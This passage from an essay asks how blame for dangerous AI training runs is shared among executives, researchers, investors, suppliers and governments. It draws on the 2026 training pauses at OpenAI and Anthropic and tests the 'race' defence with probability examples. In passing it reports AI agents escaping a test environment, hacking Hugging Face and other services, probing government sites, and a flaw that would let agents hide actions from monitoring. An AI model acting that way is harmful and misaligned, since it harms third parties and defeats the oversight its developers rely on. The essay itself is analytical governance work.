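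The panel was not a random sample. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried about them than other experts are. The panel was also 79% European or North American. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

The ratings concern remedial responsibility, so a developer rated 5 has not necessarily done anything blameworthy. The ratings also do not show how the duty is divided among a company's staff. Someone could accept all the experts' ratings and still think that the fictional laboratory's chief executive, research leads and engineers would deserve equal blame if they neglected their duties equally.

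### Can such findings justify blame by power?

Surveys of opinion cannot settle who deserves blame, and Willemsen and colleagues say that their evidence does not immediately inform the debate about how people should assign responsibility. But such evidence can help test arguments that appeal to intuition. Much of the case for assigning the chief executive more blame than her 10% share of the work would imply rests on the claim that most people would find any other result hard to accept. The studies in several countries suggest that this is true of people who have never read moral philosophy.

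Blame can also depend on who is judging, though. Hamilton and Sanders describe earlier research on Lieutenant William Calley, an American officer in the Vietnam War whose defence stressed that he had followed orders to kill civilians. Americans of higher social standing judged him more strictly, apparently because they more often believed that individuals are responsible for their actions whatever the circumstances. Americans with military experience were more lenient. Philosophers are highly educated and rarely run companies, so they may dismiss the pressures of an executive's job more easily than she would.

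An intuition is also weaker evidence if it depends on something that should not matter. If people blame a chief executive more because they assume she meant harm, the extra blame should disappear once they learn that she did not. The experiment with the spare part is more persuasive on this point, because both characters stated their motives and participants still blamed the manager more. It does not show whether they blamed him more because he could have prevented the harm or because they expected more of him.

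A better experiment would vary only the power to prevent harm. Participants could read about two chief executives who ignore the same warning out of the same indifference, each believing that one order would stop the run. The engineers would have obeyed one executive, but the chair had secretly told them not to obey the other. If participants blamed both executives equally, that would suggest they were responding to the neglected duty. If they blamed the one with real power more, that would suggest that power to prevent harm matters to them even when duty, knowledge and motive are the same.

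## What can AI executives and senior researchers stop?

In the fictional laboratory, the chief executive can halt any run alone, a research lead needs one of her two colleagues to agree, and an engineer has no say. Outsiders could not say with much confidence who holds these powers at a real AI company. But between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, stopped some of their own work several times. Those stoppages are better evidence of their leaders' power than an organisation chart.

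### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

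The next pause began on 20 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the second in three months and linked it to agents that had probed government websites. OpenAI said that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

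On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of its flagship model, because of safety concerns its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 18 November, OpenAI still cited the model as an example of one it was holding back.

Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a larger halt, in which the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026),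 Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to guard the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and to improve its alignment.

| What stopped | Who decided | For how long | Did it resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The company, naming nobody | Two weeks | Yes, by 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The company, naming nobody | Until 28 August | Yes |
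| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | The company | 20 September to 1 October | Yes, after repairs |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The company, after its researchers raised concerns | From 28 September | Not by 18 November |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | The company | Several weeks | Apparently |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | "We", in Amodei's words | At least six weeks | Planned for January |

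After these decisions, the leaders of either company could hardly claim that they are unable to halt a run, though they could say that halting one hurts the company. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. But halting a run can hurt a company only if the company is able to halt it.

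The halts were all partial, however. OpenAI kept running smaller experiments in August. Anthropic is also continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the delay, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the models the company already sells remain available. The longest recorded halt at either company may be to a release. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. Nobody has yet shown that a chief executive could stop all of a company's most advanced work for a year.

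Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Its author still believes there was some change to the schedule, because Anthropic had mentioned the delay in an investor prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. OpenAI's September pause is easier to believe because the company lost time and the pause led it to disclose flaws in widely used software.

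### Halting what nobody has noticed

OpenAI's leaders could presumably have ended the July test at any moment, but they apparently did not know that the agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. Without that knowledge, OpenAI's executives lacked the capacity to stop the attack during those days.

How far that excuses them depends on why they did not know. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It has since extended the monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If a reasonable executive would have extended it before July, not knowing excuses them very little.

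### Who can give the order

The chief executive has the clearest formal authority. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone he chooses, decides whether to release a model after a group of senior staff gives advice, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, before the company rewrote it in February 2026, likewise left the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Such rules mostly govern when a company may go ahead. A chief executive who wants to stop relies on them less, because no safety policy obliges the company to train a model.

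In its August post, OpenAI doesn't name the people who decided on the pause, and Amodei writes only that "we" decided. This is normal in company announcements, but it makes blame harder to assign. If a third company ignored the same warnings, the public would know that its leaders could have acted, but not whether the chief executive had wanted to halt and lost the argument.

A board of directors can usually dismiss the chief executive, but in practice this gives it slow and uncertain control over a training run. Directors hear about most problems from the executives they oversee, and they have to act through a chief executive who may disagree with them. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The power to remove an executive can therefore be much weaker than it looks if the staff won't accept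 its use.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group may review the company's conclusions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These powers are weaker than a right to refuse. A member of the advisory group who thinks a run is dangerous can tell the people who decide, but if the rules are the same as in 2025, she cannot make them act on her view.

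OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI is still working on the framework. Such a rule would strengthen a safety reviewer's position if her approval were required, because she could halt a run by doing nothing. Suppose the fictional laboratory required one safety reviewer's signature. Her refusal alone would then stop a run, so if she signed for a dangerous one, her degree of responsibility on Chockler and Halpern's measure would be 1, the same as the chief executive's. If the chief executive could overrule her, it would fall back to 0, at least under the official rules.

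A chief scientist, the executive who leads a company's research, has a different sort of power. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports. OpenAI paused training two weeks later, but the model's escape is enough to explain that pause. Other events are better evidence of his influence. OpenAI linked to the essay when it called for safety documentation. On 22 November, he called for shared measures of AI progress and monitoring, and eight days later Altman and Brockman published a proposal that built on his, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

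This kind of influence comes from rank and from being one of the few people who understand how the newest models behave. A warning from such a person is hard for a chief executive to dismiss, and having ignored it would be awkward if something went wrong. But Pachocki's essay appeared three days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and a chief scientist can change what his colleagues think is reasonable without being able to decide when anything stops.

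Staff below these ranks have narrow formal power, though some have more than the fictional engineers do. When OpenAI's monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts members of the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and it does not say they must wait for an executive.

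This gives fairly junior people the power to halt an activity and, because the company expects them to use it, a duty to do so. An engineer who received such an alert and let the activity continue for two hours could not say that halting it was his chief executive's job. But the power covers only one activity after one kind of alarm. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something suspicious, so the process could take an hour, by which time a ten-minute attack would be over. An engineer who thought the entire run unwise, but had received no alarm, would still have to persuade others to stop it.

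Researchers can sometimes persuade a company not to release a model, as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. They raised concerns and the company held the model back. But their warnings worked because someone with authority accepted them. If the executives had gone ahead, the researchers would have had few ways to stop the release.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

One of those ways is to leave. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was resigning rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that would be difficult or impossible to control. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

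Coxon could stop his own work immediately, and he did, but the company's work went on. He was like a person who stops pouring poison into the lake while others continue, except that his employer could also replace him. Even if it didn't, one researcher's departure would normally slow a large project only slightly.

Coxon's public statement may have achieved more than his absence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September, following resignations, warnings from former researchers and security disclosures, Altman had discussed a voluntary pause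 with rival companies at an OpenAI all-staff meeting. On 12 September, Amodei published his first call to slow the industry down.

The dates of these events don't justify giving Coxon much of the credit for them. Pachocki had published his warning two days before Coxon resigned, and the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed people for weeks. Anthropic announced the delay to pretraining almost three months after Coxon left, and Amodei does not mention any resignation among his reasons. The most one can say is that Coxon added to pressure that others had already created.

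Hubinger shared much of Coxon's fear but did not announce that he was leaving. Whether staying or leaving gives a researcher more power depends on what the company would lose. A threat to resign gives a researcher some leverage, but it is limited. Suppose a research lead at the fictional laboratory objects to a run that would take six weeks to make safe. Losing her would delay the next model by four weeks, and the chief executive, who cares only about speed, thinks there is an even chance that she means it. He would expect to lose two weeks by refusing her and six by agreeing, so he would refuse.

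expected delay from refusing her = 0.5 × 4 weeks = 2 weeks

The chief executive will refuse, even if she is certain that the lead would leave, because she would lose four weeks without the lead and six by giving way. If two leads threatened to leave and she fully believed them, she would stand to lose eight weeks, so she would give way. This is one reason why staff who want to stop something usually do better by acting together.

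The calculation also shows why scarce skill matters. If the laboratory could replace an engineer in a few days, his threat to resign carries almost no weight, however sincere he is. A researcher who resigns over one run also cannot use the threat again at that laboratory, whereas a chief executive who halts one run can halt the next. After resigning, the researcher may still have a public audience, and Coxon has had a large one. He can speak to it without an employer's approval, subject to any duty to keep secrets.

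Leaving can also mean losing money. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity in the company had vested, and Anthropic's shares began trading ten weeks later. People with children to support or a visa that depends on the job may find it much harder to resign.

### Investors and directors

Amodei has a great deal of authority over Anthropic, but he shares it with directors and, since the company began trading on 19 November, with public shareholders. The company raised about $81 billion in the largest initial offering on record. Shareholders cannot order a company to start a training run, but they can sell their shares or vote against directors who might otherwise protect the chief executive. They therefore influence him mainly by giving him reasons to avoid some decisions.

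The delay to pretraining is a weak test of that influence. Amodei announced it 11 days after the listing, but Anthropic made the decision before it had any public shareholders. Its prospectus of 26 October disclosed that it had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining for more than a month, according to Tech Trenches. The disclosure appeared among the risks to investors, along with a warning that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors, so people who bought the shares had notice of the delay. It would be a better test if Anthropic's safety work disappointed Amodei in January and he extended the delay, as he has said he would.

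The market's first reaction does not suggest much pressure. Shares rose more than 10% on the day of the announcement, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Tech Trenches puts the rise that morning at about 7% and notes that a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. The price had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, so the rise may have been a recovery. One day's trading cannot show what investors would do if a pause lasted six months and a rival took the company's customers.

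Amodei's other safety measure may show more about commercial pressure. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to investors who want new models quickly. Another explanation is that a legal waiting period, unlike Anthropic's voluntary one, would also bind all its American competitors. Amodei calls the shorter period an experiment and says he may lengthen it.

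Executives sometimes give up revenue without investors revolting. In the same week that Altman discussed a joint pause, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power for existing customers. If a company can turn away customers because of a shortage, it can presumably do the same when a model is dangerous, though a shortage is easier to explain to shareholders than a risk that may never materialise.

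Anthropic also has some protection from shareholder pressure that ordinary companies lack. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' profits with a stated public purpose. In 2023 it set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, and designed it to choose a majority of the directors. Directors chosen this way have less reason to dismiss a chief executive for a costly delay. They might also have more reason to dismiss one who refused to delay, so the arrangement gives Amodei freedom to stop and also gives the directors a way to make him stop.

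The founders' wealth may influence them more than any shareholder's vote. They received nearly $2 billion in the offering, according to UNN, and presumably still have large holdings whose value depends on the company's progress, which gives them a motive to continue but hardly excuses them for doing so.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes it is possible to build AI safely and promises that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks he would notice he was wrong and then stop. The objection seems fair. Anthropic has shown that it can delay a run, but the promise concerns something much larger, on a condition that only Anthropic's leaders can judge. If they named in advance a test result that would make them stop, outsiders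 could at least tell whether they had kept their word.

### Chips, evaluators and governments

People outside AI companies hold some of the power to stop them. Nvidia leads the market for the chips used to train AI models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that he would consider ceasing to supply a developer that acted irresponsibly, Mint reports. "It's hypothetical, but yes," he said. He would talk to the company first, and he added that Nvidia does not run other people's companies and that there is a limit to how far it judges what they do with its technology.

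Nvidia therefore has leverage over AI developers, but that leverage would work slowly. A company that loses its supplier still has the chips it has installed, so Huang could shrink or delay a future training run but could hardly stop one that was under way. A firm that rents out computers could act much faster by cutting off access. Nvidia's leverage also varies by developer, since Google designs its own chips and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's.

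Huang's opinion of the danger matters as much as his market share. He thinks people fear AI more than they need to, and he described the recent safety problems as growing pains in young companies. He does not dismiss the subject, since Nvidia is giving British researchers $250 million over five years for work on AI safety. But someone who doubts that developers are doing anything very dangerous is unlikely to decide that one has gone too far. Threatening to cut off a developer's supplies could be more useful than doing it, if the developer believed him, but he has called the idea hypothetical, which does little to make the threat believable.

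Outside evaluators can find dangers inside an AI company but have little power to stop them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent experts work inside them with access like an employee's. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Evaluators can publish a warning, which a company that invited them in will find harder to ignore than a stranger's complaint. According to thezvi, however, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet given evaluators all the access it promised, partly to protect its trade secrets.

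Governments could stop every AI company in a country at once, which neither Nvidia nor the evaluators can do. Amodei wants the United States government to have the authority to halt development of models that have become too powerful to contain easily. Many members of the Trump administration see little reason to use such a power. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause," because he expected that China would not pause.

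## Does competition between AI companies reduce their leaders' blame?

Bessent opposed a pause because he expected China to carry on, and the heads of AI companies can make the same argument about one another. If a chief executive halts her company's work, the race continues and a rival may cause the harm anyway. A careful company that stops may also leave the field to careless ones. On this defence, she has much less power to prevent the harm than her control over her company suggests, so she deserves less blame for carrying on.

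### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic once committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Most readers understood this commitment to apply regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026, citing a collective action problem in which the risk of catastrophe depends on several developers rather than one. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research.

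Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief scientist, also doubted that anyone would take the company's warnings seriously if it stopped training advanced models while others continued. Anthropic still promises to keep to its original commitments if it has a substantial lead. According to an article in Lawfare, it also expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

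Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies, gave a different reason for the change. He said the old commitments created pressure to understate what models could do in internal risk assessments. Laws that hold executives liable only for what they know create a similar temptation.

In the weak version of the race defence, halting would achieve little because the harm would probably happen anyway. In the strong version, halting would make the harm more likely, because the careful company's research, example and influence would disappear while the danger remained. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, comes close to the strong version when he writes that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also says it is reckless to build AI too fast.

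### What would halting achieve?

Suppose a run at the fictional laboratory will certainly kill 1,000 people unless somebody halts it. If the laboratory halts, a rival will cause the same harm with probability 0.7. Then, for the chief executive,

power to prevent = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3

Her order would reduce the expected deaths by 30%, or 300. That is far fewer than 1,000, but an executive who let 300 people die to keep her place in a race would have a very poor excuse. Unless the rival is almost certain to cause the harm, the weak version of the defence lowers the stakes but does not remove her duty.

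The same factor of 0.3 applies to everybody in the company. In the earlier example, a research lead who tried to persuade a colleague had a 0.75 chance of stopping the run, and an engineer who wrote to the board had a 0.05 chance. Multiplying by 0.3 reduces their power to prevent the harm to 0.225 and 0.015. The chief executive's power is still 20 times the engineer's. She therefore had more power than her staff despite the race, and if the race excuses her to some extent, it excuses them at least as much.

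The factor also applies only to harms that a rival would otherwise cause. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no competitor was about to do so instead. If another company's agents had attacked somebody else that week, there would have been more victims. The defence is better suited to a harm that can happen only once, such as humanity permanently losing control of AI.

### Changing the assumptions

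The 0.7 leaves out much of what a halt might do, such as delaying the dangerous technology long enough for researchers to find a fix. If they have a 0.2 chance of finding one and the rival would adopt it, the chance of harm after a halt falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the chief executive's power to prevent rises to 0.44.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. One company can rarely delay the field that long by stopping. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he says American developers are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a company in second place stopped, it might not delay the field at all.

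The rival might also halt. If there is an even chance that it does, the chance of harm falls to 0.35. There is some evidence that AI companies imitate each other's caution. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit independent evaluators, and its leaders proposed limits on superintelligence a few hours after Amodei's November essay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But a company gives up far less by proposing limits than by losing months of training.

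Amodei's own "Race to the Top" idea is that companies copy responsible practices because these attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, he cannot easily assume that rivals would ignore a halt. thezvi points out that Anthropic's attempt to stay ahead also induces others to race.

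The strong version of the argument, that the chief executive ought to continue, requires the rival's model to be more dangerous. Suppose the laboratory's care has reduced the probability that its own run causes the harm from 1 to 0.2, while the probability for the rival's model is still 0.7. If only the first model finished can cause the harm, and the laboratory would finish first, halting raises the chance of harm from 0.2 to 0.7, and the chief executive ought to continue. But if the rival trains its model anyway, and the two risks are independent, the chance of harm when both go ahead is 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.76. Halting would then reduce it slightly, to 0.7.

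Amodei gives reasons to think that a careful company makes the others safer. It can publish techniques that they adopt, and its models can help defend against models others have built carelessly. If the laboratory's own chance of causing harm were 0.2, and its presence reduced the rival's from 0.7 to 0.5, the chance of harm with both running would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Halting would be worse, because it would leave the rival's chance at 0.7. With these figures, the same would hold for any reduction to below 0.625.

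| Assumption | Chance of harm if she continues | Chance of harm if she halts | Her power to prevent it by halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival may cause the same harm | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The delay may also produce a fix | 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| The rival may halt too | 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| The rival is worse, and whoever finishes first settles the matter | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| The rival is worse and goes ahead anyway | 0.76 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
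| The rival is worse, but the laboratory's presence makes it safer | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

The strong version is therefore not absurd, but much depends on whether a careful competitor makes the others safer or faster, which is hard to establish. It probably does both. The people best placed to estimate which effect is larger run the companies, and they have a financial interest in concluding that it is the safety effect.

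### Would somebody else have done it?

Suppose a factory pays a lorry driver to tip chemicals into a river, and another driver will do it if he refuses. His refusal would save nobody, yet few people would excuse him. He is still to blame for what he put in the river. The race defence, that a competitor would do the same anyway, concerns only the failure to prevent a harm. Contributing to a harm is a separate wrong, so a chief executive who directs a training run that she knows is wrongly dangerous cannot use this defence to excuse her part in it.

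In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but needs work. A colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops such weapons. If George declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian would tell him to accept. Williams doubted that this was obviously right, because he thought each person is specially responsible for what he does.

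Many people would still let George take the job, but only because he would do it differently from the zealot. If he worked as fast and with no more care, he would lose that excuse. Amodei can say Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, but he can hardly say it is slow. WPXI reports METR's estimate that the company is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. So his defence has to rest on care and on what the company does with its influence.

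### "Cannot" and "will not"

Transformer objects that Anthropic says it "cannot" make some commitments alone when it should say it "will not". The objection is right about ability. The prospect of losing revenue, staff or a lead over competitors might excuse a leader for not halting, but it does not make her unable to halt.

If a careful company loses its lead and its safety research stops, however, the public may also be less safe. This loss belongs in the estimates of harm above, where it can count in favour of continuing. An executive who has counted it there should not count it again as a personal sacrifice that she cannot be expected to make.

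Anthropic conceded in its policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others rushed ahead without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". It thought that situation likely, which is a sensible reason to revise a policy but does not excuse continuing a dangerous training run now.

The old pledge may also have created a duty, as Rosa's promise to water the tomatoes did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. Recruits may have joined the company, and lawmakers may have waited to regulate, partly because of the pledge. Anthropic can reply that a voluntary policy always allowed for revision, and it did announce the change openly. But people who relied on the pledge still have a complaint, whatever OpenAI or Google does.

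### Who made the race?

Clarke's man who released the sharks could not save the drowning child, but he was responsible for being unable to. Leaders who say that the race limits them may be in a similar position, since some of them helped to start it and could have foreseen it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a paper on cooperation between developers, quotes OpenAI's charter, which promises that the company will stop competing with a careful project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and will help it instead. The promise strongly suggests that OpenAI expected rivals.

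Amodei acknowledges that being the leading company "accelerates the field", but he claims that Anthropic has reduced the overall risk. He is not admitting that Anthropic created the race. OpenAI existed before Anthropic, Google had been working on AI for years, and somebody else might have taken Anthropic's place.

One can allow for both points by asking how much of the rival's danger the leader created. Suppose the rival would have caused the harm with probability 0.4 if the fictional laboratory had never existed, and that competition with the laboratory raised this to 0.7. If the founder halts now, she removes only 0.3 of the expected harm. But if she foresaw the effect of competition and had no good reason to risk it, the danger she created should not reduce her blame. Her excuse should then count the rival's danger as 0.4, which leaves her responsible for a loss of 0.6. A chief executive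 who arrived last month can count the full 0.7 in her excuse, since she inherited the race.

### Acting on rivals and governments

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both stopped than if both continued. But a company that sincerely would pause if its rivals verifiably did is not in a prisoner's dilemma, because it prefers a joint halt to continuing while the others stop. It lacks assurance that its rivals would pause too, and its leaders can help to provide that assurance.

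Staff at several companies asked for this in July. Fortune (2026) reports that their letter called for tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Amodei's September plan would begin with evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China. His five principles for legislation in November went further than voluntary agreement:

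- Companies would assess the risks of new models, including before training them or using them internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models.
- Independent evaluators would have access like an employee's.
- Companies would wait before using a new model to improve its successor.
- Regulators could block the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities.

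In an essay on 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers promise not to cross certain limits until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He gave no figure for the first limit and no date. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

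These proposals would weaken the race defence if companies adopted them, because a company that stopped at a common limit would know that its rivals had to stop there too. They also show that leaders can influence the race itself. The race reduces everyone's power to prevent harm in the same proportion, but most engineers cannot persuade a competitor's chief executive or draft a bill that senators will read. If a leader could halt her own run and also negotiate the rival's probability down from 0.7 to 0.5, her power to prevent harm would rise from 0.3 to 0.5, while an engineer's would stay the same.

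Competition law makes it harder for AI companies to slow down together, because an agreement between rivals to do so could look like an illegal agreement to restrict output. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about this discourages companies from cooperating on safety. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei wants governments to provide limited exemptions. Until they do, a leader has some excuse for not signing a joint pause, but not for failing to ask for an exemption. The law also doesn't forbid her to halt her own company's training run.

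### Do the leaders act on their warnings?

In January, before any of these proposals, Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argued that Amodei's policies did not match his fears. He expected extremely powerful AI within one or two years, yet he wanted to start with laws that made companies disclose more and add binding rules later. California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a fairly light disclosure law. The article also criticized him for warning about undemocratic countries while letting some of them invest in Anthropic.

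Amodei has since answered part of this. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for governments to have the power to block the release of dangerous models, and in November he extended the proposal to training. But the contrast between warning and conduct remains. In September he worried that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Anthropic has since delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

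A leader's warnings cannot excuse her. They show that she knew of the danger, so she cannot plead ignorance. But it would be perverse to blame her more than an equally well-informed executive who kept quiet, since he also deprived the public of a warning.

OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that would burden its smaller competitors. He says its lobbyists want the rules to cover models trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, when the leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. If that is accurate, the threshold deserves criticism, but a self-interested proposal can still reduce risk. A leader's motive affects how much credit she deserves, but whether she has used her leverage well depends on what the rule would do.

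### Saunders's principles and the lesser evil

William Saunders worked on safety at OpenAI for three years and resigned because he had lost trust in its leaders. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, defines racing by its justification. A person races when she does something that would otherwise be bad because she thinks it is better for the world that she wins than that somebody else does. Such reasoning is easy to abuse, so he proposes eight principles:

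1. Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority possible for risky decisions.
2. Impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
3. Decide in advance when and how to stop racing.
4. Keep accurate information about the state of the race.
5. Weigh how bad an opponent's victory would be against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously try the alternatives.
7. Do not give power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.
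8. Notice when you can no longer uphold your principles.

Saunders had the Manhattan Project in mind. Many scientists joined it to build an atomic bomb before Hitler did. One of them, Joseph Rotblat, left once it was clear that Hitler would not have one, but most stayed. A leader who adopts the fourth principle would have to keep checking whether the rival she fears is still in the race, and Saunders warns against continuing to race when that rival is gone.

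Anthropic writes that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of advanced AI. This could be a reason to protect the lead or to give up some of it for safety. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities a country would lead in, by how much and for how long, and nobody can apply the fifth principle without answers to these questions.

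The second principle is the most demanding. Saunders suggests that benefits of 1.1 times the costs are not enough to justify a grave risk to others, and that perhaps ten times would be. Continuing falls short of a tenfold ratio even where it is the laboratory's better choice. If the outcome depends only on who finishes first, continuing removes a 0.7 chance of harm from the rival and adds a 0.2 chance from the laboratory, a ratio of 3.5. If the laboratory's presence makes the rival safer, continuing removes a 0.2 chance and adds a 0.1 chance, a ratio of 2.

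Someone who defends choosing the lesser evil can fairly object that so strict a rule would make the chief executive stand aside while the world became more dangerous. Saunders says he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting where failure is irreversible, but in this example both choices risk the same irreversible failure. If her figures were certain, she should continue. A better argument for a wide margin is that her figures are uncertain, and she and her rival may each sincerely believe the other is the careless one. Saunders would have independent people review the case, including some with no money or power at stake. A leader who has obtained such a review, tried the alternatives and still finds that continuing is the lesser evil does no wrong by continuing. A leader who relies on her own estimate without examining it has much less of an excuse if it proves wrong.

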